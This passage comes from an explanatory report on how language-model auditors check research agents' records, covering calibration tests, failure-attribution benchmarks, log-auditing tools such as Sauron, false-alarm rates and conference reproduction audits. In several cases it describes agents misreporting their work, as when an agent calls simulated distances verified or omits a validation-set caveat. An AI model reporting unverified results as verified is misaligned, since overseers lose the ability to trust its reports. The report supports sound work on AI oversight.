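4. Count how many of the draws are below the true value. This count, from 0 to 99, is the true value's rank.
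5. Repeat the whole procedure many times. Bai and Ho did so 500 to 1,000 times for each model.

Because the model generated both the true value and the data, the true value is a random draw from the posterior for that dataset. If the sampler is correct and its draws are roughly independent, the true value is one of 100 draws from the same distribution and is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. In 1,000 repetitions, each tenth of the ranks should contain about 100 results, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 9.5. If the sampler's draws are usually too high, the true value will rank low too often, and a chart of the ranks will slope.

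With NUTS, the chart sloped for a parameter that describes how preferences vary between people. The error had not shown up in the earlier comparison because that comparison covered average preferences, not this parameter. After the correction, the chart was flat.

Other errors needed different tests. HART, another method that the agent added, predicts people's preferences from their characteristics.

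| Error | Result that looked fine | Result that exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| HMC and NUTS used the reciprocal of the correct scale for their steps | Averages close to the reference on two choice models | Neither sampler settled on a stable answer for a third model |
| NUTS built its path incorrectly | Averages close to the reference | Simulation-based calibration |
| HART pulled every coefficient towards zero with the same fixed strength | A correlation of 0.991 with the original program's predictions | Averages for 11 of 14 coefficients were outside the tolerance |

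The step-size error had little effect on the choice models because all their unknown quantities had similar ranges. Every step was wrong by about the same factor, and the samplers' automatic tuning compensated. In the third model, one quantity had a range about nine times wider than the others, so no single adjustment could correct all the steps.

Bai and Ho reported these results themselves, and Li and colleagues didn't repeat every test. In seven of the report's eight projects, people defined the tests and judged the results, so the case is weak evidence that a model auditor would choose the right test without help.

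Simulation-based calibration only checks a sampler against the model that generated the simulated data. If that model had included HART's fixed strength, the ranks could have looked correct even though the method differed from the original. Calibration also needs hundreds of runs, which is practical for a sampler that finishes in seconds or minutes. For a neural network that takes a day to train, 500 consecutive runs would take more than 16 months, whereas the random-label test in the bird project needs only one extra training run.

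## Can a model audit a record too long to read closely?

A language model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once. This limit is called its *context window*, and everything the auditor is using has to fit within it, including its instructions, the paper, the code, the logs and its own notes. A project with millions of lines of code and logs won't fit, so the auditor has to work with parts of it.

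A model can also overlook evidence that does fit. Before producing each new token, it gives every token in the window a weight that determines how much that token contributes. The weights add up to 1, so the tokens compete for them. Suppose one token carries the evidence the auditor needs, and its relevance score is 10 points higher than the scores of *n* irrelevant tokens. The standard formula gives it this share of the weight:

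weight = e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + *n*)

The share is 41% with 32,000 irrelevant tokens and 2% with a million. A real model calculates many sets of weights, and training can widen the gap between the scores, so a longer input doesn't have to reduce accuracy, but in practice it often does. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which accuracy fell as inputs grew and as the relevant evidence moved towards the middle. In the SciCoQA test, too, models missed more discrepancies in longer prompts, although nearly all the prompts fitted in the models' context windows.

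### Ways round the limit

Auditors have several ways of coping with a long record, and each can lose something:

| Method | What the auditor reads | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Passages that match a query | Evidence in unexpected words, and things that are missing |
| Splitting | One piece at a time | Links and contradictions between pieces |
| Summaries | A shorter version of the record | Details that the summary leaves out |
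| Linked checkpoints | An index, then the entries it points to | Anything that the research system didn't save or link |

In the bird project, a search for "warning" finds the missing column only if the program printed that word. If the program printed "1 input imputed" instead, the search misses it. No search of the logs will reveal that `evaluate.py` drops short clips, because it drops them without printing anything.

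Splitting the record can also cause false alarms. An auditor that reads the configuration file separately from the trajectory will find a learning rate of 0.01 but miss the command that changed it to 0.001. A summary might list five finished runs and a best score of 91.4% but omit the other four scores.

DiscoveryAgent, Queen and colleagues' research system, combines summaries with checkpoints. When the conversation of the agent directing the research grows too long, a model replaces the earlier turns with a summary of the hypothesis, the results so far and the next steps. After each round, one agent merges the new findings into a shared memory. A second marks passages that could be shorter and rates the risk of losing detail, and a third makes only the low-risk cuts.

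DiscoveryAgent keeps the full record outside these summaries. It saves a checkpoint for every query the directing agent sends to another agent, along with a readable copy of the question and answer. It also saves each version of the code, labeled with the round and the query. An auditor can therefore start from a claim, find the query behind it and open the code as it stood at that moment.

Such an audit found a real error in a genetics project that ran for 13 rounds. In Round 3, the research agent needed to identify paralogs, genes that arose as copies of one another. It grouped genes by the first letters of their names, so all genes starting with "CD" counted as one family. The groups made no biological sense, which undermined the round's conclusion.

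### Altered claims in three research records

In November 2026, Queen and colleagues tested whether auditors find false claims more easily in this kind of record. They used reports from three systems that had worked on the same task, classifying stars whose brightness varies. The systems were DiscoveryAgent, Kosmos (an autonomous research system), and a general coding agent repeatedly prompted to continue.

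The researchers took 50 claims from each report and had Claude models falsify 25 of them, for example by changing a number, exaggerating an effect or removing a caveat. They did this five times per report, with a different selection of claims each time. The auditor, a GPT-5.6 model running in Codex, labeled each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain, and only "misrepresented" counted as a flag.

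GPT-5.6 Sol averaged an F1 of 0.965 when auditing DiscoveryAgent's indexed checkpoints. That is slightly fewer than two mistakes per 50 claims, counting both missed and wrongly flagged ones. Sol did worse on Kosmos's record of 50 separate bundles of notebooks and outputs, and on the coding agent's unstructured folder of logs, code and results. Two other versions of the model, Terra and Luna, came close to Sol on the checkpoints, but their scores fell more on the other two records.

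Queen and colleagues also gave Sol the altered reports without any record. Its F1 fell to 0.268 for DiscoveryAgent, 0.135 for Kosmos and 0.315 for the coding agent. With half the claims false, scores this low mean that it missed most of them. The auditor evidently needed the records, and its misses suggest why some were harder to use:

| Record | Change to the claim | Audits that caught it | Where the evidence was |
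|---|---|---|---|
| Kosmos | Raised the data coverage in one colour band from 44.3% to 58.7% | 3 of 6 | In an output that the dataset summary only pointed to |
| Kosmos | Lowered the confusion between two rare classes from 43% to 34% | 5 of 9 | In a notebook's output, outside the main results table |
| Coding agent | Raised the F1 scores for rare classes | 7 of 9 | In summaries that mixed results from different versions of the model |
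| Coding agent | Removed a warning about reusing the validation set | 0 of 3 | Spread across separate experiments |

The missing warning is the most serious of these. A validation set is data for choosing between models, but the coding agent also used it for the final evaluation. This inflates the result because the chosen model won partly by luck on that data. If an agent tries 20 equally good models whose scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best score will be almost two points too high on average. No number had been altered, so an auditor had to connect the experiments that chose the model with those that evaluated it to notice the problem.

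The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the index, because each record came from a different system and had its own claims and false versions of them. DiscoveryAgent's record kept its advantage among false claims that other models rated as similarly hard to spot. But the test used only one run from each system, and the records may have differed in other ways that affected the auditor.

The 0.965 is also weak evidence about very long records, because DiscoveryAgent's star project had four rounds and 38 queries, far fewer than the largest projects. The test measured only whether the report matched the record, not whether the research was sound.

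### Finding the faulty step

Once an auditor knows something is wrong, it helps to find the step where the error entered, because everything that depends on that step may need redoing. Most tests of this skill use runs by agents that answer questions or fix software, and the auditor knows in advance that the run failed.

Who&When, a 2025 benchmark, contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents. People labelled the decisive mistake in each run, meaning the step whose correction would have avoided the failure. The original study reported that models named the right step in 25.5% of the runs in the short set and 8.8% in the long set, according to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026).

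In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) asked models to find and classify every error in a run. Four annotators had marked 841 errors in 148 runs. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored only 11% for getting both the location and the type right. Some runs were too long for the models' context windows. *AgentCompass* (2025) gives separate scores for *TRAIL*'s two kinds of task. Gemini scored 18.3% on web research and 5.0% on software repair. The software repair runs are markedly longer, according to *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026), but length may not explain the whole difference, because a different agent produced them.

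Newer models do much better on Who&When. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, published these results in October:

| Model | Right step, short runs (about 9 steps) | Right step, long runs (about 29 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.8% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 50.8% | 35.7% |
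| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42.9% | 28.6% |

Every model did worse on the long runs. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 63 short runs and 28 long ones, so the ranking in the last column means little, because a single long run changes a score by 3.6 points. Simply asking a recent model now works about as well as an elaborate system built on older models. *FALAT* (2026), one such system, traces how the steps depend on one another, and in June it reached 46.0% on short runs and 29.1% on long ones.

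Zheng and colleagues also found that small models hold more information about the faulty step than appears in their answers. They trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activity, using runs where the faulty step was already known. With Qwen 7B, the classifier identified the right step in 47.6% of short runs, compared with 14.3% for the best prompt. Part of that gap may come from the classifier learning where labels usually fall. The researchers didn't run this test on the large commercial models, whose internal activity isn't public.

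Scores are lower on records that more closely resemble a research agent's. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* tested GPT-5.4 inside Claude Code on runs by agents that search for information and write reports. The model identified the first error in 24.3% of the easier runs and 7.3% of the harder ones, which had more complex trajectories or subtler errors. Working in Claude Code instead of answering directly raised its score by less than three percentage points in either group.

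Long software runs are also difficult to audit, even with generous scoring. *TRAJDEBUG* reports scores that count an answer as right if it names the labelled step or one of the three steps before it. On this measure, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 69.0% on Who&When's short runs, 32.8% on its long runs and 19.8% on runs from SWE-Bench Pro, a demanding software benchmark.

### High scores without reading

A rule that always names the last step can beat a model that reads the whole run. Naagarajan and Streif tested this rule on runs from τ-bench, in which an agent handles requests from airline or shop customers. On three sets of failed runs, the rule was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time, and a GPT-4o auditor did worse on all three.

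The rule works because of how these runs were labelled. Most of the agents failed by giving up and handing the customer to a person. In these cases no single action had made the goal impossible, so the label went to the step where the agent gave up, which is usually the end. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failed runs and found a step that made the goal unreachable in only 66 of them. In those runs that step tended to fall in the middle, and rules based on position did little better than chance.

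GPT-4o often chose an earlier mistake, which may be more useful to someone repairing the agent. Mistral Small 24B had the same difficulty, but its accuracy on one airline set rose from 41% to 85% once its instructions specified that giving up counted as the decisive step. Much of its earlier error therefore came from using a different definition of the decisive step.

Naagarajan and Streif recommend subtracting the accuracy of the best position rule from every score:

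lift = auditor's accuracy − best position rule's accuracy

This weakens some earlier results, but not all of them. On Who&When's short runs, always naming the first step is right 16% of the time. On its long runs, always naming the last step is right 12% of the time, which beats the original 8.8%. Recent models still beat these fixed guesses by wide margins, about 36 points for GPT-5.6 Terra on short runs and about 27 for Opus 4.8 on long runs.

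The best fixed guess for where the first error occurs depends on the benchmark. *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026) collects runs by AI systems doing scientific tasks, and 116 of the runs contain an error. Always guessing the first step is correct for 68.1% of those 116 runs, and always guessing the last step is never correct. *OpenDiscoveryTrace* attributes this partly to its setup, in which a run usually starts with a tool call.

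A trained auditor's accuracy may also depend on the kind of agent it learned from. *RecordRoute* (2026) describes a model trained to find the faulty step in a run. The model was right in 82.0% of runs on tasks it hadn't seen in training, but in 49.0% of runs by unfamiliar agent systems. Always naming the last step scored 49.4% on those unfamiliar systems.

Planted errors can also be recognizable from their wording. *Who&When Pro*, a successor to Who&When, produced 12,326 failed runs by replaying successful runs up to some point and then inserting an error. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) built a simple classifier that processes the words of one step at a time. It can't compare steps, so it can't detect, for instance, that an agent says a book is ready to move when an earlier step shows that the agent hasn't found it. Yet it identified the planted error in all 311 runs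 by one agent system and in 95.2% of 3,276 runs by another. GPT-4.1, given whole runs, identified 58.8% in the first group.

In that group, the agent's written reasoning also stopped right after the planted error. Small models that Xu and Gao trained on these runs learned to rely on this and scored nearly 100%. When the researchers added plausible reasoning to the later steps, the trained models lost 31 to 99 points. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which were not trained on these runs, lost at most 9. A developer who trains an auditor on research logs with planted errors should therefore also test it on logs with naturally occurring errors.

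### Evidence already in the record

Other agents, like the research agents that Fei and colleagues studied, often fail even though the record already contains evidence of the error. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs, mostly from Who&When. In 68 of them (72%), the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but the agents acted on it in only seven. In 41 runs, at least one agent had received the evidence but none mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. For example, one agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms it was checking as verified.

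The errors also entered early, typically about a fifth of the way through. In 37 of the 88 Who&When runs, Wang and colleagues placed the error's origin before the step the benchmark's annotators had labelled. Often the plan already contained a false assumption, and the labelled step acted on it. An auditor that reads only the end of a long trajectory would miss such an assumption.

Claude read each run and recorded the evidence behind these figures, and no human annotators measured Claude's reliability. Wang and colleagues also excluded runs longer than 200,000 characters, or roughly 50,000 tokens. The 72% therefore doesn't cover longer runs, in which the evidence may be just as common but harder to find.

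A text search, which didn't depend on Claude's judgement, showed that 26 of the 58 long runs in Who&When had crashed when a content filter blocked the lead agent. In 25 of them, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The benchmark's labels attribute 21 of those 25 failures to another agent. An auditor that correctly reported the crash could therefore lose points, so the published scores on long runs are less certain than they look.

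### Tools that read logs

Sauron, a tool from Scale AI, keeps the full record outside the model's context window and retrieves small pieces of it. The user supplies a list of criteria, such as "the total in the report matches the account data". A model called the investigator then searches broadly for relevant events and reads specific values. In one example, it found a total of $1,147 in a saved report and $1,832.48 in the data the agent had retrieved.

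The investigator must cite an exact source for every claim. A fixed program compares exact values with the source. A separate model checks claims that need interpretation. It receives only the claim and the cited passage, so the investigator's earlier reasoning can't influence it. Sauron accepts a verdict only if verified claims support it, and it saves those claims as a receipt that a person can check.

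Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron on 100 runs by a personal-assistant agent, with human verdicts on 2,586 criteria. Using GPT-5.6 Sol, Sauron reached an F1 of 0.96 for about $3 per run. Gandalf, the strongest competing tool, reached 0.92 for about $4. By default, Gandalf inspects the final files but not the record of how the agent produced them. Sauron's lead was larger on criteria about the agent's actions, many of which leave no trace in the final files.

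In a second test, Sauron detected 97% of 637 planted faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the matching clean runs. Two competing tools did worse even when they received the entire record, so access to the full record alone doesn't explain Sauron's result. Sauron also did better than Gandalf and TRAIL's own auditor on the TRAIL runs.

A research project would be harder. The typical assistant run had only 53 recorded events, and each run came with about 26 criteria for Sauron to check. An auditor of the bird project would have to come up with the check for short clips itself. Sauron also has a fixed budget. If the budget runs out, it marks every unresolved criterion as unmet, so it could raise many false alarms on a very long record.

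*AgentCompass* presents a commercial tool for finding errors in the logs of working agents. On TRAIL, the tool scored 65.7% for locating errors in web research and 25.0% in software repair, compared with 54.6% and 23.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Location scores are hard to compare across papers because Sanayei and colleagues define location accuracy as a form of recall, while *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* defines it as a form of precision.

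Another approach is to audit the run while it is still going. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentForesight*, trained a small model that reads the record so far after every step and either lets the agent continue or raises an alarm. An early alarm could save days of computation in a research project. But the auditor has to decide without seeing later evidence, such as an impossible final score, and the record still grows with every step.

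The AgentForesight model beat GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on both its developers' test set and Who&When. Xu and Gao examined the developers' test set, which mixes planted and natural errors. GPT-4.1 and a classifier that sees only the words of the current step were each right on 82 of the 163 failed runs. The classifier found 65.7% of the planted errors and GPT-4.1 found 48.1%, but on natural errors the classifier found only 20.0%, compared with 54.5% for GPT-4.1.

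## How often do auditors flag sound work, and who sorts it out?

An auditor can find every flaw by flagging every project, so recall means little without the false-alarm rate. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, report that recall on errors in policy evaluation papers rose from about 30% in early 2025 to 99% in July 2026, when they ran Codex 5.6 Sol on their single-error test. But they measured precision with an earlier model, Codex 5.5, so the 99% doesn't show how much sound work Codex 5.6 Sol would flag.

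### What a flag is worth

In ReAgent's test, 28 of the 96 repositories (29%) had flaws. ReAgent flagged 23 of those 28 (82% recall) and 16 of the 68 sound ones (a 24% false-alarm rate), so 59% of the repositories it flagged were flawed. If only 50 of 1,000 repositories were flawed, an auditor with the same rates would flag about 41 of the 50 and about 224 of the 950 sound ones, and only 15.5% of the flagged repositories would be flawed.

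This is easier to calculate with odds, the number of flawed projects divided by the number of sound ones. A flag multiplies the odds by a ratio that doesn't depend on how common flaws are:

odds after a flag = odds before × (recall / false-alarm rate)

ReAgent's likelihood ratio is about 3.5. If 50 of 1,000 repositories are flawed, the odds that any given one is flawed are 50/950, or about 0.053. A flag raises those odds to about 0.18, which is the same 15.5% probability.

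Flaw rates do vary this much between research agents. The next table applies ReAgent's rates to the shares of papers that contradicted their own files in Zhang and colleagues' comparison. The results are only an illustration, because ReAgent looked for somewhat different flaws in different projects.

| Research agent | Papers with a flaw | Flagged papers that would be flawed | Flagged papers to check for each flawed one |
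|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 77% | 92% | 1.1 |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 31% | 61% | 1.6 |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 5% | 15.5% | 6.4 |

As research agents improve and fewer papers are flawed, a larger share of an auditor's flags will be false unless its false-alarm rate also falls. If 5% of papers were flawed and ReAgent's recall stayed the same, its false-alarm rate would have to drop from 24% to about 4% for half the papers it flagged to be flawed. If another auditor caught half the flawed papers and flagged 2% of the sound ones, 57% of the papers it flagged would be flawed. It would also miss more flaws, so the choice between them depends on how much time reviewers have and how much harm a missed flaw would do.

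### How settings change the false-alarm rate

Zhaohe Dong measured both rates for CrossAudit under several settings. The first of two studies on code used 110 short Python functions, written by Claude Haiku 4.5, that passed visible tests but failed hidden ones. It used another 150, which passed both, to measure false alarms.

CrossAudit's auditor grades each finding as blocking or advisory. A function normally counted as flagged if at least one reading produced a blocking finding. In the table, "any finding" means advisory findings counted too. The last column is the ratio from the odds formula.

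| Auditor and setting | Recall | False-alarm rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, one reading | 10.7% | about 4.5% | 2.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, eight readings | 30.0% | 16.0% | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, eight readings, any finding | 34.5% | 19.3% | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, eight readings, one extra rule | 60.9% | 36.7% | 1.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra, four readings | 32.7% | 10.7% | 3.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, eight readings | 3.6% | 3.3% | 1.1 |
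| Claude Sonnet 4.6, eight readings, any finding | 59.1% | 34.0% | 1.7 |
| Three auditors combined, 20 readings | 48.2% | 36.0% | 1.3 |

Each extra reading gives the auditor another chance to notice a defect and another chance to object to sound code. Eight readings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Terra's recall and more than tripled its false alarms. Of the 33 defective functions it caught, 17 came up in only one of the eight readings. Requiring two readings to agree would have removed some false alarms, but it would also have reduced the number of defective functions caught from 33 to 16. The eighth reading still added almost two points of recall, so further readings would probably have found more defects, with a similar increase in false alarms.

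The decision rule can reverse the ranking of two auditors. If only blocking findings count, GPT-5.6 Terra caught 33 defective functions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught four. If any finding counts, Sonnet's recall is almost 25 points higher than Terra's. Sonnet noticed many possible problems but rarely graded them as blocking. The software also ran Sonnet at a setting that makes its answers nearly identical each time, so it gained little from rereading. These figures therefore can't show which model is better at finding defects.

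The extra rule in the fourth row is one sentence in the auditor's rulebook telling it to look for behaviour that the visible tests don't cover. It doubled recall over eight readings and more than doubled false alarms. In a related experiment, the auditor read 56 defective functions once, and the rule raised the number it flagged from 10 to 25. Dong also checked whether the extra flags led to better code after one round of revision. The share of functions that passed the hidden tests rose by 5.4 percentage points, but the uncertainty was large enough that the true effect could be zero.

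The second study used SciCode, a benchmark that divides research problems from 16 scientific fields into steps, each with tests written by scientists. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the code for each step. The auditor, which was not shown any tests, read 81 programs that had failed and 150 that had passed.

At first, the task description opened with the whole research problem, although each program was supposed to implement only one step. The auditor objected to some sound code because it didn't solve the whole problem. Dong then left the programs unchanged but rewrote the description so that it named the one function to deliver, gave the larger problem at the end as background, and exempted functions from earlier steps.

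| GPT-5.6 Terra on scientific code | Recall | False-alarm rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole problem as the task, eight readings | 87.7% | 68.7% | 1.3 |
| One step as the task, eight readings | 72.8% | 36.0% | 2.0 |
| One step as the task, one reading | 61.7% | 19.8% | 3.1 |

The new description reduced the number of sound programs flagged from 103 to 54, and the number of defective ones flagged from 71 to 59. Some of the 12 lost catches may not have been real, because an auditor that objects to a program for solving only one step is credited with a catch if the program also happens to contain a bug. The bird project's auditor could make the same mistake if it received only `prepare_data.py` and instructions to check a study of birdsong. It might report that the code never trains a network.

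A single reading with the clearer description had the best ratio of the three, so rereading isn't always worth the extra false alarms. Even then, the auditor flagged one sound program in five. Dong cites a similar 2026 result by Chelate and Heuer, in which model reviewers caught nearly all the flaws planted in statistical scripts but also flagged 17% to 50% of the correct scripts.

### Flags on items that only looked sound

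Some of these false alarms are the experimenter's mistakes, because the flagged work does contain errors. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 12 supposedly clean packages of scientific results, and eight of them had errors. Six gave the wrong source for the program's inputs, one described a quantity as having no unit when the program's own documentation gave one, and one made both mistakes. If these eight packages count as flawed, four false alarms remain among 66 clean packages, and the false-alarm rate falls from 16% to 6%.

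An earlier trial of the same study had a more basic fault. The report described a run of the program that no file in the package carried out. The auditor correctly blocked the packages for this. Dong added the missing script, threw out the trial results and started again.

Other flags are hard to classify as right or wrong. In the study of data tables, all four of GPT-5.6 Terra's flags on clean tables were requests for fuller descriptions of the columns. Those requests are reasonable, but they don't show that the data is faulty.

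Passing a set of tests doesn't prove that code is correct either. In a repeat of the first code study, the auditor flagged 20 of the 150 functions that had passed every test. A model extracted the inputs mentioned in the flags, and the researchers ran each function and a reference solution on them. Their outputs differed for two functions and matched for nine, and the other nine flags contained no usable input. A difference could still mean that the instructions allow more than one answer, and a match on one input doesn't rule out a bug elsewhere in the function.

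Models made all these judgements and no person rated any of the flags, so the corrected 6% depends on a model's assessment of which flags were right. Claude carried out the studies under Dong's direction.

### Two mistaken audits

The Agents4Science audit of submission 284 shows how one factual error can spread through a report. The project, BadScientist, generates fake papers to see whether AI reviewers will accept them. Its configuration file names the OpenAI models GPT-5, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. In the published audit, dated 14 October 2025, Claude Code reported that none of these existed "as of January 2025" and rated the problem critical. OpenAI had released GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini in April 2025 and GPT-5 that August. Claude Code had probably relied on training data from before those releases instead of looking the names up.

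Three of the five inconsistencies that the audit lists between the paper and the code are about these model names. The audit also gives the supposedly missing models as one reason for judging the code unlikely to reproduce the paper's results, and it advises reviewers to ask the authors whether the names were codenames or typing errors. Asking would have wasted the authors' time, because a reviewer could have dismissed the flag in a minute by checking OpenAI's list of models.

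The audit's summary lists seven red flags, including the one about the models. Three others cover things that the audit itself lists as expected: the configuration file leaves out the authors' private access keys, the program contains instructions for writing deceptive papers, and those papers contain invented data. That leaves three for a reviewer to pursue: the missing results, the missing code for calculating the paper's statistics, and the missing data for checking the AI reviewers. The audit's high risk grade may therefore have been right even though one of its two critical findings about the code's basic setup was wrong.

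The second mistake happened at a much larger project, ICML 2026 Open Reproductions, which invited people to use coding agents to try to reproduce the claims of the conference's papers. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers in 19 days and extracted 35,908 claims. The automated judging marked at least one claim as false or contested in 23% of the papers.

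Some of those verdicts turned out to be wrong. Dong and colleagues recount that the organisers withdrew one claim that had compared runtimes in different units. If one program takes 2 seconds and another takes 500 milliseconds, comparing only the numbers makes the slower program look 250 times faster. A deterministic check can catch this error if every runtime is recorded with its unit, but not if the agent has already copied the numbers into a table without units.

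Independent teams also reached conflicting results on 242 of the papers, so an automated verdict often couldn't be final. The organisers had a model, the Logbook Judge, check every published record. But they read the records themselves before confirming the prize winners, according to Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026), the organisers' page for the project.

### An audit of 36 conference papers

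In the STAI-X 2026 audit, Yukun Dong and colleagues included a step to keep failed checks from automatically becoming complaints. For each table and figure, a checker agent using GPT-5.5 recorded whether the code produced new output, what problems came up and whether the output matched the paper. A separate verifier agent then decided whether the authors needed to do anything, considering what the authors had said in advance about the result, the 30-minute limit on each check and the conference's rules.

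| | Authors needed to act | No action needed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code produced output | 3 | 45 | 48 |
| Code produced no output | 17 | 68 | 85 |
| Total | 20 | 113 | 133 |

The verifier judged that the conference had no need to send the authors a request after 68 of the 85 unsuccessful checks. Limits on time or computing power affected about half of the 133 results, and authors can't fix those limits. In one case, the full experiment needed five hours, far beyond the limit, but the checker could still see, without running it, that the core code was missing. Three successful runs produced output that was incomplete or didn't match the paper.

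Human reviewers approved 20 requests across ten papers. Fourteen were about missing code, nine of them in a single paper. Dong and colleagues don't report how many requests the agent originally proposed. Its final records mark exactly 20 results as needing action, so either the reviewers approved everything or the records already include their decisions. The figures therefore don't show how many false alarms the reviewers removed.

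All ten groups of authors updated their code, and two also revised their papers. This suggests most of the 20 requests were justified, but it isn't conclusive. Papers with unresolved requests couldn't enter the proceedings, so authors had a reason to comply even with requests they thought were wrong.

A second audit, this time with GPT-5.6 Sol, examined the authors' changes and recommended closing 15 of the 20 issues and keeping five open. The reviewers closed two of the five without asking the authors for anything more. In one, the agent had reported that a calculation was missing, but a reviewer found it elsewhere in the code. In the other, the reviewer accepted a figure of running times that could be reproduced from the authors' own measurements, although nobody had repeated all the measurements. The reviewers closed the last three after getting further explanations from the authors and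 doing more checks.

The agent recommended closing 15 issues, but for six of them it had confirmed only that the missing code was now there, without reproducing the result.

In the first audit, the agents spent 6.3 hours running commands, or about 11 minutes per paper. The second audit took a median of 22 minutes per paper and used about 13 million tokens on each. Dong and colleagues don't report the reviewers' hours, which are probably the scarcer resource. The reviewers approved requests, compared every regenerated plot with the one in the paper, read the authors' replies and decided when to close each issue. One question to an author led to a closed issue within 15 hours, but most of that was probably waiting time.

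### How authors' checklists swayed the agent

Before the STAI-X audit, authors filled in a checklist with a row for each table and figure. In each row, they stated which command produces the result, how long it takes, how closely the output should match, and whether the submitted files can reproduce all, part or none of the result. To see how much these answers influenced the agent, Dong and colleagues repeated the audit of the ten papers that had received requests. They ran it three times with the completed checklists and three times with blank ones, covering the same 39 results each time.

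With completed checklists, the agent asked for action in 68 of 117 judgements (58.1%), compared with 84 of 117 (71.8%) with blank ones. Of the 39 results, 13 drew fewer requests with the completed checklist, three drew more and 23 drew the same number. A completed checklist could increase requests by listing material that was missing from the files. For one figure, the checklist listed a script that the files didn't include, and the agent asked for it in all three audits with the completed checklist. In an audit with the blank checklist, the agent noticed the same gap but didn't think it needed repair.

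Fewer requests don't necessarily mean fewer false alarms, because a checklist could also cause the agent to miss a real problem. One checklist called for a table assembled from saved results. In all three audits with that checklist, the agent assembled the table and looked no further. In one audit without it, the agent traced the table back to the code that had generated the data and found that the code used a different threshold from the paper's.

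The agent also wasn't fully consistent. Given the same completed checklists, it asked for action on 22, 25 and 21 of the 39 results in its three attempts. All ten papers had already received requests, so the experiment didn't test what a checklist does for a paper with no known problem.

Whoever fills in a checklist can also mislead the auditor on purpose. Dong and colleagues cite a 2024 test on papers for NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, in which a model judged authors' checklist answers against their manuscripts. Rewriting the explanations in those answers made the model's evaluations more favourable, although the manuscripts stayed the same. A research agent would normally fill in its own checklist, so an auditor could use the answers to locate files and estimate running times, but should test the rest independently. In the bird project, the checklist answer "average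 the values in the results file" would steer the auditor away from `prepare_data.py`, where the leak is.

### The work of sorting flags

STAI-X reviewers had only 20 approved issues to follow up, but larger audits can produce thousands. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, ran a model on 4,452 packages of code and data from five economics journals. The model flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices. At half an hour per article, a person would need 1,730 hours to check them, or roughly a year of full-time work.

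A second model can remove some of the bad flags before people see them. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues describe AuditOwl in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*. It first compares a paper's claims with its code, then runs a separate pass that tries to refute the findings. They applied it to 100 randomly chosen NeurIPS 2025 papers, 87 of which had code it could retrieve. After the second pass, 609 findings remained, a median of seven per paper. AuditOwl supported about half of these findings with a small program that a reviewer could run.

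Eleven machine learning researchers judged 120 of AuditOwl's findings, from 30 papers, and considered two incorrect and another ten trivial. This result is far better than scicode-lint's, whose judge confirmed only about half of its flags on new papers. However, the two systems look for different things, and the researchers may have trusted AuditOwl's evidence too readily. The abstract doesn't separate the effects of the first and second passes, and a pass that removes doubtful findings may also remove correct ones.

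A low error rate per flag doesn't resolve the base-rate problem. Most of AuditOwl's findings concern incomplete code or differences between the paper and the code. It found code for every traced result in only 8% of the papers. By that standard, hardly any paper is completely sound, so nearly every flag can be right. A reviewer with seven correct findings still has to decide whether any of them changes the paper's conclusion. Iversen and colleagues had AuditOwl grade the findings by severity, and it rated 388 of the 609 high or medium. Reading only those would save about a third of the work, if the grades are reliable.

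When models do all the sorting, it can take many rounds. Claude wrote the reports on Dong's studies, and GPT-6 Astra reviewed them with access to the raw records. Astra approved each report after three to 21 rounds. On one day it refused five reports, which then took a total of 31 more rounds to be approved. Most of the later objections concerned Claude's repairs from the previous round, not the original study.

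The reviews found real errors. For example, one study's software had read the wrong records, so every comparison between model families in that study had to be recalculated. Once the inputs were right, Astra reproduced the calculations and found no arithmetic errors. Most of its refusals were about what the reports concluded from the numbers, and Dong considers its judgement there unreliable. A research team that uses a model this way could let it recheck the figures by itself and have a person decide disputes over interpretation.

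## Do auditors miss the same errors that research agents make?

An auditor may find a smaller share of the errors in a research agent's work than its recall on errors in general suggests. Fei and colleagues found that agents sometimes notice an error and leave it in, and another copy of the same model should be able to see those errors. Errors the agent never recognised are harder to catch, because an auditor with the same misunderstanding won't recognise them either. In the bird project, the agent may have shuffled the clips because it treats every clip as an independent example, even when several come from one recording. An auditor that makes the same assumption will see an ordinary random split in `prepare_data.py` and pass it.

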